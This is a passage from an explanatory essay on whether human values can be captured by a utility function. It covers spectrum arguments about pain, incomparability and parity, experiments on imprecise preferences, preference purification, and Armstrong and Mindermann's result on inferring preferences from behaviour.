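| 2 | 81 | 100 days | 8,100 |
| 3 | 72.9 | 1,000 days (2.7 years) | 72,900 |
| 4 | 65.6 | 10,000 days (27 years) | 656,100 |
| 22 | 9.8 | 10²² days | 9.8 × 10²² |
| 44 | 0.97 | 10⁴⁴ days | 9.7 × 10⁴³ |

Ten days at 90 look clearly worse than one day at 100, and a hundred days at 81 look worse still. The same reasoning applies at every later step. After 44 steps the intensity is below 1, and by the fourth premise this faint ache must be worse than the day of agony. But many people would choose the ache, even though it lasts far longer than the universe has existed.

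### Accepting the end or giving up transitivity

Some people accept that the ache is worse. They can then keep every step in the chain and use a simple utility function, such as one that multiplies intensity by duration. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) defends the corresponding view about dust specks in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*.

This position has a drawback when outcomes are uncertain. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) gives the example of a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 percent, and then keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each swap looks good, because the payoff grows so much and the risk barely changes. After 50,000 swaps, the person has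 less than one chance in 10²¹ of an unimaginably long life, and soon dies.

Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it always ranks a tiny chance of a large enough payoff above a guaranteed good one. If people should maximize expected value, a theory is reckless exactly when it sets no limit on how valuable a payoff can be. The same problem arises with harms. Someone who thinks that suffering gets worse without limit as it lasts longer should prefer a guaranteed thousand years of misery to a one-in-a-trillion chance of some much longer misery.

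Rachels and Temkin instead question transitivity. Temkin suggests that different considerations may matter in different comparisons. Duration matters a lot between two pains of similar intensity, but very little between agony and a faint ache. This describes the intuitions well. But if each step makes things worse and the end is still better than the start, no utility function fits, just as none fits Ruth's preferences about sugar. Someone with these preferences also couldn't choose among the 45 pains in the chain. Every pain after the first is worse than the one before it, and the first is worse than the last, so whichever they picked, another would be better. The experiments with gambles found few people with stable circular preferences, but none of those gambles involved contrasts this large.

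### Rejecting a step

Someone who wants to keep transitivity and still prefer the ache to the day of agony has to reject at least one step. They could hold that pain of a given intensity can only get so bad, however long it lasts. Suppose t days of pain at intensity i have a badness of i × t/(t + 10). The day of agony then has a badness of 9.1, the next two pains in the table have 45 and 73.6, and the faint ache at the end has only 0.97, so the person can prefer the ache. But the badness falls from 73.6 to 72.2 at the third step, so they also have to prefer nearly three years of pain at intensity 72.9 to a hundred days at intensity 81. Another formula would put the first rejected step somewhere else.

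Beckstead and Thomas call the corresponding view of risk timid, because someone who holds it would turn down enormous gains to avoid tiny increases in risk. Timidity also makes distant events oddly relevant. If the value of happy lives has an upper limit, the value of one more life depends on how many there already are, including in places that nobody can affect.

A threshold is another way to reject a step. Suppose any pain above an intensity of 50 is unbearable, and worse than any amount of pain below it. The seventh step, from 53.1 to 47.8, is then an improvement, however much longer the pain lasts. But a second at 50.1 would also be worse than a century at 49.9. A commenter on *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* asked whether anyone would choose ten years of annoying pain to avoid a 1-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of a tenth of a second of excruciating pain. Someone with a strict threshold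 would have to choose the ten years, unless they ignored very small risks. Few people live like this, since most will risk an agonizing injury to drive to a restaurant.

*Qualitative differences* replies that a boundary can be real without being sharp. A man who loves orange may choose to have one room painted orange rather than sixteen painted a shade close to red, even if he can't say where orange ends and red begins. In the same way, the paper argues, people can distinguish annoyance from agony without knowing where one becomes the other.

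If the boundary is vague, it is less of a problem that nobody can name the step where the chain breaks. Removing one grain of sand seems to make no difference to whether something is a heap, but each step in the chain replaces a pain with one that is almost as strong and lasts ten times as long, which looks clearly worse and is harder to dismiss. People who appeal to a vague boundary still have to say that some of these steps don't clearly make things worse.

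### Limiting which harms add up

Other philosophers think that only some harms to different people add up. In *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014), Alex Voorhoeve argues that a smaller harm should count against a larger one only if it is serious enough by comparison. It is serious enough if a person could reasonably choose to avoid suffering it themselves rather than save a stranger from the larger harm. In his view, enough lost legs can outweigh a death because a person may refuse to lose a leg to save a stranger's life, but no number of headaches can, because nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache.

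This rule fits many people's judgments about headaches and dust specks, but it can lead to circular choices. Suppose that a sprained ankle is serious enough to count against a lost leg, but not against a death. We should then save a thousand legs rather than one life, and a billion ankles rather than a thousand legs, but one life rather than a billion ankles. Voorhoeve accepts that the right choice between two groups can depend on who else needs help. A utility function that gives each group a fixed number can't represent such choices.

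Another commenter on the essay about dust specks goes further and argues that pains in different people never add up because nobody feels them together. Taken strictly, this would mean that a thousand people each breaking a leg is no worse than one person breaking a leg. Neither view helps with the forty-four-step chain, because a single person feels all the pain in it.

### Are intuitions about huge numbers reliable?

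People who accept that the ache or the dust specks are worse often reply that the opposing intuition is the less reliable one. The evidence about birds gives them some support. If people offer about the same sum to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000, their reaction to 3^^^3 dust specks probably doesn't reflect the number. They may be picturing one speck in one eye, which is obviously better than torture. They may also be failing to picture how long the faint ache lasts, since nobody can imagine 10⁴⁴ days.

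Paul Gowder objected that the case for adding up harms also rests on intuition. Yudkowsky replied in *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”* that ethics has to start from intuitions, but that people can use some of them to correct others. For example, most people agree on reflection that saving more birds is better, even if the amount they say they would pay doesn't reflect that.

This reply weakens the third premise, but it also affects the first. At ten times the duration per step, the pain outlasts a human life by the fifth step, so most of the comparisons in the chain are as hard to picture as its end. We could avoid this by fitting all 44 steps between one day and 80 years, but each pain could then last only about 26 percent longer than the one before it. It isn't obvious that making a pain 10 percent milder and 26 percent longer makes it worse. Each pain in the original chain seems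 clearly worse than the last because the durations grow so fast, but that growth soon takes them beyond anything people have experienced.

People who accept the later steps are therefore relying on a general rule that much more of nearly the same pain is worse. The rule works well for toothaches that last an hour or a day, but everyday choices can't show whether it holds without limit. Suppose one utility function gives n headaches a badness of n, and another gives them n/(1 + n/1,000,000,000). For a million headaches, the two differ by only 0.1 percent, far less than the noise in people's answers. But badness in the second function never reaches a billion, so if a death has a badness of ten billion, no number of headaches can outweigh it. In the first function, more than ten billion headaches would. Someone could answer every question about everyday headaches firmly and consistently, and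 a researcher still couldn't tell which function was theirs. If they also firmly believe that no number of headaches is as bad as a death, that belief would rule out the first function, even though that function fits all their everyday choices.

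## Can two options be neither better, worse nor equal?

Even an ordinary choice between two ways to spend an evening may have no exact answer, though it involves none of the unimaginably large numbers in the dispute about dust specks. Several philosophers argue that a person can prefer neither of two options without finding them equally good. If they are right, no single utility function fits that person's preferences, but a set of utility functions can.

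### An evening out and one dollar

Nora feels a headache coming on. She can go out with friends and have the headache all evening, or take a pill that prevents it but leaves her too drowsy to go out. She thinks it over and prefers neither. Then a friend offers her a dollar to come along. Going out with the dollar is better than going out without it, but she still doesn't prefer it to taking the pill.

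If the two evenings had been equally good, adding a dollar to one would have made it better than the other, because anything better than one of two equal options is better than both. It didn't, so the evenings weren't equal, even though neither was better.

*The Possibility of Parity* (Chang 2002) calls this the small-improvement argument. Ronald de Sousa published a version in 1974, and Joseph Raz later used the example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Incommensurable Values*, Leonard Savage had already hinted at the argument in 1954, and Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa.

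The argument may undermine the first section's proof that a stubbed toe has exactly one price, because that proof assumes completeness. If some offers are neither better nor worse than avoiding the stubbed toe, nor equally good, a stubbed toe may have no exact price.

Nora's behavior alone couldn't show that her preferences are incomplete. Suppose she finds the evenings exactly equal, but the noise in her choices, s, is $5. By the earlier formula for noisy choice, the extra dollar raises her chance of going out only from 50 to 55 percent. The argument therefore depends on what Nora judges after careful thought, not on what she chooses.

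Chang also gives a version of the argument that doesn't rely on anyone's judgment about a particular pair. Nora would certainly go out for $500, and would certainly stay in if going out cost her $500. Chang assumes that when options are this different, a single dollar can't make the difference between worse and better. So at some sum between the two extremes, going out must be neither better nor worse than staying in. The two evenings can't be equal at that sum, because then 50 cents more would make going out better and 50 cents less would make it worse, and those two offers are only a dollar apart. Someone who believes in exact prices will reject Chang's assumption. If Nora's price for going out is $20.50, going out is worse than staying in at $20 and better at $21.

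### Incomparable, on a par or vague?

Raz concludes that such options are incomparable, meaning that no comparison of their overall value is true. He thinks money and companionship are incomparable too. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them money to leave their spouse for a month, and Raz argues that refusing to compare the two is part of being capable of companionship. But unlike someone with a protected value, he doesn't rank companionship above money, because he thinks people who choose the money aren't acting against reason.

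Chang thinks the options are comparable, but by a fourth relation that she calls parity. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative, and they worked in such different fields that "equally creative" seems wrong too. But Mozart was clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor. Chang imagines a series of sculptors from the bad one to Michelangelo, each slightly better than the last in a single respect. If such a small difference can't make a comparable pair incomparable, Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. As with the chain of forty-four pains, each step seems plausible, but the conclusion depends on all of them being true.

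In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome argues that it is vague which option is better, just as it can be vague whether a man is bald. He treats a vague word as a collection of precise meanings, or sharpenings, and counts a statement as definitely true only if it is true on all of them. On one sharpening of "better", Nora's evening out might be better even if it costs her $20, while on another it might be better only if someone pays her at least $40. Every sharpening includes a sum that makes the two evenings exactly equal, so it is definitely true that such a sum exists, although no particular sum is definitely the right one. On this view, the small-improvement argument fails at its first premise, that neither evening is better, because it is only unclear which one is.

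Broome's main reason for preferring vagueness is that hard choices come in degrees. As the payment for going out rises from $10 to $30, the case for going out seems to grow stronger. Vagueness explains this, because going out is better on more and more sharpenings (ways of making "better than" precise). If the evenings were incomparable or on a par throughout that range, going out would be just as definitely "not better" at $30 as at $10. Broome admits that this isn't conclusive, since the degrees could have another source.

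Broome used to rely on a stronger argument, the collapsing principle, which says that if A is definitely not better than B, and it is unclear whether B is better than A, then B is definitely better. This would rule out such half-clear cases, which we should expect at the edges of incomparability. Luke Elson found a counterexample. When he plans a holiday, he prefers any large country to any country that isn't large, and otherwise doesn't care about size. France is a borderline case of a large country, and Ireland is definitely not large. So Ireland is definitely not better than France, and it is unclear whether France is better than Ireland. The principle implies that France is definitely better, and therefore definitely large. But the same reasoning about France and China implies that France is definitely not large, which is a contradiction. Broome now accepts that the principle has exceptions,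 though he considers this one contrived.

In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang objects that people can settle a vague question by deciding where to draw the line. Once we stipulate that a certain man counts as bald, there is nothing left to ask, but if Nora stipulates that going out counts as "better", she still has the question she started with. Magnell (2024), in *Vague Disagreements*, replies that people who explain hard choices by vagueness needn't accept that a stipulation always settles a vague question. This seems right for a word like "better", because Nora wants to know what to do with her evening, and deciding how to use the word doesn't tell her.

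### Is Nora only unsure?

A simpler explanation is that one evening is better for Nora, or the two are exactly equal, and she can't tell which. Her failure to respond to the dollar would then show only that she doesn't know her own ranking precisely enough.

Chang answers with a choice between a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. Someone who has tasted both may judge that neither tastes better, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea but not better than the coffee. This person seems to know everything relevant, and nobody else is in a better position to say which drink tastes better to them. The philosopher Jeff McMahan suggested to her that the memory of the coffee may fade while the person tastes the tea. Chang replies that we could use two dresses instead, since a person can see both at once.

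The reply works better for dresses than for pains. Nora can't experience a headache and a headache-free evening at the same time, so she has to compare them from memory or imagination. The cold-water experiment suggests that people can misjudge which of two pains was worse within minutes of feeling them, even though only they felt them.

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, in *The case for comparability*, argue that one of the three standard relations always holds between any two things with some value, because all comparative expressions work like "taller". Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, challenge one of their premises, that anything good is better than anything that isn't good. Even if Dorr and colleagues are right, Nora's difficulty could come from either ignorance or vagueness, because one of the three relations also holds on each of Broome's sharpenings.

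### A set of utility functions

If a person's preferences leave some pairs of options unranked, a single utility function misrepresents them, because it ranks every pair. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* notes that even ordinal numbers cannot represent two incommensurable options, since one number must be higher than the other or they must be equal.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, dropped completeness but kept the other axioms of expected utility theory, including transitivity and independence. They proved that a set of utility functions can represent such preferences, as long as the possible prizes form a closed and bounded range. One gamble is then at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. If the functions disagree about which of two gambles is better,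 the person neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them.

Suppose a person's price for a stubbed toe lies between $2 and $10. Each function in the set uses one price in that range and assigns an offer a value equal to the money minus that price. No stubbed toe and no money has a value of 0.

| Offer for one stub | Value at a price of $2 | Value at a price of $10 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
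| $1 | −1 | −9 | Refused |
| $5 | 3 | −5 | Undecided |
| $6 | 4 | −4 | Undecided |
| $20 | 18 | 10 | Accepted |

The two middle rows reproduce the small-improvement argument. Every function ranks a stubbed toe plus $6 above a stubbed toe plus $5, but whether either is better than an untouched toe depends on the function.

The functions for $2 and $10 are enough to represent these preferences. A function with a price of $5, for example, is a mixture of five-eighths of the first and three-eighths of the second, since 5/8 × 2 + 3/8 × 10 = 5. Whenever the $2 and $10 functions rank two options the same way, so does the mixture. Different sets of functions can therefore represent the same preferences, which Dubra and colleagues' uniqueness result allows.

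The set can also rank gambles whose outcomes the person can't rank. Consider two bets on the same coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | Stubbed toe and $6 | Untouched toe and $1 |
| Second bet | Untouched toe and no money | Stubbed toe and $5 |

Whichever way the coin lands, the person is undecided between the two outcomes, so reasoning separately about heads and tails gives them no reason to prefer the first bet. But if p is the price of a stub, the first bet has an expected value of (7 − p)/2 and the second (5 − p)/2, so the first is worth $1 more under every function. Caspar Hare introduced this kind of case in 2010 and argued that people should take the improved bet, which here is the first.

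The four readings disagree about what the range from $2 to $10 represents:

| Reading | What lies between $2 and $10? | Is there one correct utility function? |
|---|---|---|
| The person is unsure | One exact price that they don't know | Yes |
| Vagueness | An exact price on each sharpening, with nothing to decide between them | Not definitely any particular one |
| Incomparability | Offers with no ranking against an untouched toe | No |
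| Parity | Offers on a par with an untouched toe | No |

A set of functions can represent any of these patterns, but it can't show which reading is correct. Chang objects that a ranking with gaps doesn't distinguish options that are on a par from options that are incomparable. Wlodek Rabinowicz has proposed a definition of parity that a set of functions could represent. He counts two options as on a par if it is rational to prefer the first and equally rational to prefer the second, so each function could represent one set of preferences that a rational person may have.

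A person with gaps also needs some way to choose, and choosing freely each time can cost them money. Suppose they have agreed to stub a toe for $6. They are undecided between this and not stubbing it, so they cancel. Later they are undecided about stubbing it for $5, so they accept, and end up with a dollar less for the same stub. No single function in the set justifies both changes, because cancelling requires a price of at least $6 and accepting requires a price of at most $5. Chang suggests that when two options are on a par, a person can commit to one and thereby gain a reason to stick with it. People who treat their first price for an annoying sound as a precedent may be doing something similar.

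### How wide are the ranges?

In an experiment on randomizing, Agranov and Ortoleva analyzed 148 students' answers to lists of choices. In one list, the students compared an even chance of $20 or nothing with sure sums from $0 to $20. For each sum, they could choose either option or split ten chances between them, for example three for the lottery and seven for the sure sum. Someone who maximizes expected utility would gain nothing by splitting the chances, and would be indifferent to doing so for at most one sum.

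Seventy-two percent of the students divided the chances between the lottery and the money for more than one sum. Their ranges went from $5.30 to $11.90 on average. If we count only the sums for which they gave each option at least a 40 percent chance, 53 percent still had a range, from $8.30 to $10.90 on average. When the same students had to choose one option, most switched from the lottery to the money at a sum inside their wider range.

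Agranov and Ortoleva doubt that noise explains these answers, because the ranges extended well beyond the sums near indifference. Most of the students with a range also gave the money a steadily higher chance as the sum rose, instead of jumping back and forth.

Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, asked people how well they knew their own valuations. In one experiment, 500 people stated the guaranteed sum that was worth as much to them as a lottery. They then said how certain they were, from 0 to 100 percent, that they "actually" valued the lottery within 50 cents of that sum. In more than 80 percent of decisions, they were less than fully certain. People who reported more doubt also varied their answers more when they faced the same problem again.

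### Gaps in value or in self-knowledge?

Not knowing an exact price isn't enough to make someone want to randomize. Suppose a person thinks their price for a stub is equally likely to be anywhere from $2 to $10. The average is $6, so they should accept $7 and refuse $5, and a coin toss wouldn't help them in either case. As Agranov and Ortoleva point out, the standard models of people who perceive their own values imprecisely don't predict randomizing, because these models assume expected utility. Their data are therefore evidence against the view that people both have exact prices they don't know and maximize expected utility.

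The data don't prove that people have gaps, however. Someone could rank every sum against the lottery and still prefer a mixture of the two to either one. Others may randomize out of habit. In *Stable Randomization* (2020), people faced twenty copies of the same choice at once, and a sizable share varied their answers in every kind of task, even when one option was plainly better, which gaps in value can't explain. Agranov and Ortoleva also mention a 2020 experiment by Permana in which people could answer "I am not sure what to choose" and get an even draw. Few seemed to want this, although the wording may have put them off. In the earlier coin-toss experiment, people also rarely randomized when it cost them money.

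*Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) offers evidence that fits the idea of gaps better. It reports that people's answers to repeated choices between lotteries varied more when prominent features, such as the chances of the best and worst outcomes, conflicted. The difficulty of the task didn't explain the variation. The features of Nora's evenings also conflict, since one has better company and the other has less pain. But there could still be an exact ranking that the conflict makes hard to find.

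Enke and Graeber's results suggest that at least some of the doubt comes from a lack of self-knowledge. When they wrote the odds of a lottery as a mathematical expression, people became less certain of their valuations. The lottery was the same, so its value to them presumably hadn't become less definite, only harder to work out. But their model and their question about what people "actually" value both assume that each person has a best answer, so someone with no exact valuation could only report doubt. They acknowledge that their measure can't identify the source of the doubt, and that people may not know their true preferences or may struggle with the calculation. When a stub is certain, pricing it requires no calculation with odds, so people may be surer of its price than of a lottery's.

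In *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, Enke and Graeber report that people who worried about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. This suggests that many of them thought there was a right answer they might be missing. But someone for whom neither option is better, and the two aren't equal, could also follow advice because it gives them a way to decide.

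The test suggested earlier for the discovered-preference hypothesis could help here too. Suppose advice leads two similar groups to start with different prices for a stubbed toe. If their average prices converge as they feel the pain, they probably had exact prices that they didn't know. If the averages stay apart, the advice probably settled a price that experience left open.

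## Can a utility function be built from the stable part?

People answer most firmly when an offer is far too low or far more than enough. A researcher can use these answers as fixed points for a utility function, but they don't determine most of the function. To fill in the rest, the researcher has to make assumptions about how harms combine and which answers are mistakes.

### How little five firm answers fix

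Suppose a person would stub a toe for $20 but not for $1, would take a headache for $50 but not for $5, and finds the headache worse. They give the same five answers every week. A utility function that prices the stubbed toe at $2 and the headache at $40 fits these answers, but so does one that prices them at $18 and $19.

If harms add up, so that ten stubs are ten times as bad as one, the two functions disagree about whether ten stubs are worse than a headache:

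| | One stub | Ten stubs | One headache | Which is worse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First function | $2 | $20 | $40 | The headache |
| Second function | $18 | $180 | $19 | The ten stubs |

Other prices fit too. Across all the prices that fit, a headache could be as bad as anywhere from just over one stubbed toe to nearly fifty. Each of these functions ranks its options consistently, so the axioms of rational choice give no reason to prefer one over another.

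More questions about prices would narrow the range. An offer of $10 for a stub would separate the two functions, because it is above the first function's price and below the second's. If the person never wavered, the researcher could keep making offers halfway between the highest refused and the lowest accepted, and five offers would shrink the $19 range for a stub to about 60 cents. People waver near their price, so the researcher would have to stop earlier, but rough limits can be enough to compare harms. Suppose the person refuses $6 and accepts $12 for a stub, and refuses $24 and accepts $30 for a headache. If harms add up, the price for ten stubs is between $60 and $120, while the price for the headache is at most $30.

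Without additivity, the same answers don't determine whether ten stubs are worse than the headache, because questions about a single stub can't show how the harm grows with the number of stubs. The prices people put on saving birds grew much more slowly than the number of birds, and their prices for stubs might do the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, the price of ten stubs is only 3.2 times the price of one, or $19 to $38, and either harm could be worse. With an elasticity of 0.1, the price is about $8 to $15, and the headache is worse. Stubs could also get worse as they accumulate, since a blow to a sore toe hurts more.

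Asking about several stubs helps, but the researcher still has to assume something about the numbers not asked about. Say the person wants $8 to accept one stub and $14 to accept two. If prices follow a smooth curve with the same elasticity throughout, ten stubs cost about $51. A weaker assumption is that each further stub makes things worse, but by no more than the one before. The third to tenth stubs then add at most $6 each, so ten cost between $14 and $62, which again leaves the comparison with the headache unsettled. If the person also wants $31 for five stubs, the researcher needs to assume only that ten stubs are worse than five to settle it.

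Nobody can ask about every case this way. Twenty kinds of small harm, each of which can happen up to ten times, have nearly 7 × 10²⁰ combinations. If all harms add up, twenty weights, one for each kind, are enough to calculate the total for any combination. The person's answers provide the weights, but the researcher has to assume that harms add up. Consistent answers don't confirm that assumption, because Afriat's theorem guarantees only that some utility function fits them, not that an additive one does.

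### Keeping the rankings that no choice contradicts

A researcher also has to decide what to do when answers conflict. Suppose someone's price for a stub is $8 in most settings but $10 after seeing a high number, an increase slightly smaller than the one in Bologna. Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose using only the rankings that a person never contradicts. In their terms, a person unambiguously chooses x over y if they never choose y when x is available, regardless of what number they have just seen or which option is the default.

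This person always refuses offers below $8 and always accepts offers above $10, so those rankings remain. Between $8 and $10 they sometimes accept and sometimes refuse, so there is no ranking. More generally, Bernheim and Rangel prove that if in each setting a person maximizes some utility function, and any set of options can come up in any setting, then the person unambiguously chooses x over y exactly when all of these functions rank x higher. These functions form a set like the one that can represent incomplete preferences.

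These rankings can't form a circle, even if the person's choices between pairs do. Ruth prefers one lump of sugar to two, two to three, and three to one. If someone offers her all three amounts at once, she has to pick one of them. If she picks one lump when three are available, she no longer unambiguously chooses three over one, so those two amounts have no ranking. One lump still ranks above two, and two above three. Picking two or three lumps would break the circle in the same way.

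The rule is so strict that a single slip removes a ranking. Even in the clear kidney cases, people occasionally went against their usual choice, and for them the ranking would disappear. Bernheim and Rangel therefore let researchers exclude choices in which people misunderstood their options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of cars because they look only to the left, but this doesn't show that they want to be hit. To exclude a choice, Bernheim and Rangel want evidence, such as a test of what the person knew, that the person failed to process some information. Such evidence would be harder to find for a price of $10, since the person who asked for it fully understood the deal.

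Bernheim and Rangel's rule also doesn't extend a person's preferences to new cases. It applies to choices that a researcher has observed or can already predict. If the researcher has only the five firm answers about stubs and headaches, the rule keeps all five, and both original functions still fit them.

### Is there a rational agent inside?

Other economists go further and try to correct the mistakes by asking what a person would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. If it worked, it could replace the range from $8 to $10 with one price.

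In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that purifying preferences treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Psychologists have studied the shell, which includes loss aversion and the effects of hunger and attention. But economists who purify preferences assume that the agent inside is rational without giving a psychological account of it.

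The mug experiment illustrates the problem. Owners priced the mug at $7.12 and choosers at $3.12. Owning the mug seems a poor reason to more than double its value, so at least one price looks wrong, but nothing in the experiment shows which. Infante and colleagues give a similar example from Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, who asked workers to choose a snack for delivery a week later. Workers were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack if they were asked in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier, even though the delivery time was the same. Hunger explains the difference, but knowing that doesn't settle whether an apple or a chocolate bar was the right choice.

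Some mistakes are uncontroversial. Infante and colleagues mention people who buy energy from an expensive supplier when a cheaper one sells an identical product. Someone who takes $15 for a stub when they could have had $20 for the same stub makes a mistake of this kind. In both cases the amount of money is a standard outside the person's own judgment, but there is no such standard for whether avoiding a stub is worth $8 or $10.

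Defenders of purification can drop the inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* does so by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. Purified preferences could then be the ones a person would have if their attitudes fitted together, whether or not those preferences already exist in the mind. This answers the psychological objection, but the mug's owner could make their attitudes fit together at $3.12, $7.12 or any price in between.

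*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* connects the disagreement to two principles. The first is that a person's welfare doesn't depend on irrelevant features of the context. The second is consumer sovereignty, or respect for people's own choices. When choices vary with the context, a researcher who wants a single price has to overrule some of them.

### Letting people correct themselves

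Researchers could ask people which of their own choices were mistakes, rather than decide for them. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first gave participants an incentive to report which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, then had them choose between lotteries. Participants whose choices broke an axiom they had endorsed could change the choices or withdraw their endorsement.

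In their 2019 working paper, Nielsen and Rehbeck report that a majority of participants wanted to follow the axioms and revised their lottery choices to fit them. They conclude that most violations were mistakes. In a shorter online experiment, mistakes were also correlated with response times and measures of cognition.

These results support describing values with a utility function, because they suggest that many participants regard consistency as their own standard and not just an economist's. But when Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people arguments for and against such an axiom in 1974, many continued to violate it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that experiments of this kind involve some "education" or "preaching". Participants who have just read a principle in general terms may revise their choices partly because the experimenter seems to expect it.

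Bernheim and Rangel raise a more basic doubt, which is that a person choosing between two of their own earlier choices is making another choice in another setting. A researcher who gives that choice priority has to judge that its setting is better than the others, and a further choice could contradict that one too. The judgment seems reasonable when the person can see the principle and the conflicting choices side by side, because they have information they lacked before. It is less reasonable when they revise their choice only because of a different mood or a leading question.

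The axiom also doesn't determine which preferences to revise. Someone with the conflicting preferences about $3,000 and $4,000 from the first section can become consistent by changing either one. If they give up their preference for the certain $3,000, the utility of $3,000 is less than 0.8 times that of $4,000, and if they change the other preference, it is more. Nor can the axiom help with stubs and headaches, since both of the original functions already satisfy it.

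### Why behaviour can't separate values from mistakes

A researcher cannot tell a person's values from their mistakes without further assumptions, however many choices the researcher observes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function, much like a utility function, assigns a number to each action in each situation. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and includes all the person's biases and errors. The researcher sees only the behaviour, which many different pairs of reward function and planner can produce.

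Armstrong and Mindermann give three very simple pairs that fit any behaviour whatsoever:

| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| 1 for whatever the person does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| −1 for whatever the person does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| 0 for everything | Ignores rewards and does what the person does |

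Someone who refuses to stub a toe for one cent but agrees for $1,000 may dislike pain, like money and choose what they like best. The same choices also fit someone who loves pain, hates money and always chooses what they like least, or someone who doesn't care about either. All three descriptions predict the same answers to every question, so asking more questions can't show which is correct.

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair has to contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, and a program that does this needs only a few more lines to become one of the three pairs in the table, so no other pair can be much simpler than those three. A realistic pair would also have to specify the person's biases, such as how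 much an irrelevant number affects their price for wine and for chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that this makes it more complex. A realistic pair is also about as simple as its exact opposite, in which both the values and the planner are reversed.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if two theories always make the same predictions, either will do for prediction. But predictions aren't enough for a friend who wants to help the person who stubbed their toe. The friend should move the furniture out of the way if the person dislikes pain, but leave it where it is if they secretly love pain.

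In practice, people have little trouble with such cases because, as Armstrong and Mindermann explain, they share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. If we assume that people don't systematically choose what they like least, we can infer that an untouched toe is better for this person than a stubbed toe and one cent. That assumption is modest, but a researcher needs a stronger one to treat the rise from $8 to $10 as a bias rather than a real change in how much the person minds pain. The impossibility result therefore casts much more doubt on the exact exchange rate than on the ranking.

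Evidence about how people think can help too. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She decides to stay in, which fits two explanations. She may want to win money and be judging Bob's hand by the odds. Or she may be judging it by his confidence and want him to win because she hopes to seduce him. A researcher who could see that she had calculated the odds from the cards would have good reason to think she wanted the money, provided they knew which processes in her mind represented the cards.

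### Armstrong's synthesis

Armstrong's proposal for building a utility function starts from such mental processes. He defines a partial preference as a comparison someone makes within a mental model of a situation, usually between two possibilities that differ in a single respect. "I wish I were rich rather than poor" is one example, and "I'd rather stub my toe and get $20 than do neither" could be another. Each partial preference has a weight for how strongly the person holds it. Armstrong treats this definition as an assumption people choose to make rather than something they could discover from behaviour.

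Asking a question can create a preference, so Armstrong wants to use short, simple hypothetical questions that don't lead people far from their normal state of mind. He would then group similar partial preferences, extend each group to new situations with machine learning, and combine the results in a weighted sum. Meta-preferences (preferences about one's own preferences, such as a wish to be less biased) can change the weights. Preferences about extreme situations would count for less, because people's usual concepts may not apply there.

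In a simple version, suppose a person's answers imply two prices for a stub, $8 with a weight of 3 and $10 with a weight of 1. The weighted average is (3 × 8 + 1 × 10) / 4 = $8.50. If the person also strongly prefers not to let irrelevant numbers influence them, the $10 answer gets no weight and the price becomes $8. Bernheim and Rangel would leave the price undetermined between $8 and $10, while Armstrong would settle on one price, based partly on the person's own views about which influences to trust.

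Armstrong admits that partial preferences conflict with one another and leave much undefined. He warns that a utility function could agree with all of them and still be useless because it fits only the cases people have considered. He therefore describes his utility function as a construction and aims for an adequate result rather than the one correct answer. He still wants a utility function because he expects it to be more stable than other ways of representing preferences and easier to apply to new situations.

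In one of his examples, a robot sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins. He combines the robot's slightly conflicting preferences into a single utility function without much difficulty. When purple cubes arrive, he finds three ways to extend the function to cover them. Which is best depends on how the learning method extends concepts, on the designer's default choices, or on the robot's own meta-preferences. The robot's preferences about red cubes could be completely stable and still not determine how it should treat purple ones.

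Critics doubt that the extension can work for people. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's “Research Agenda v0.9”* objects that the proposal has too many hand-designed parts, and compares it with early work on image recognition, which larger models with fewer such parts eventually surpassed. It also warns that people's views about how to combine their preferences could be disastrous if anyone acted on them.

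Its author adds, in a discussion below the essay, that people who agree about every everyday case can still disagree completely about new ones. One person may value being healthy, while another values keeping a body with the usual organs. They would make the same choices today, but if technology could replace failing organs with machines, the first might accept and the second refuse. Similarly, the two functions for stubs and headaches fit the same five answers but give different answers for ten stubs.

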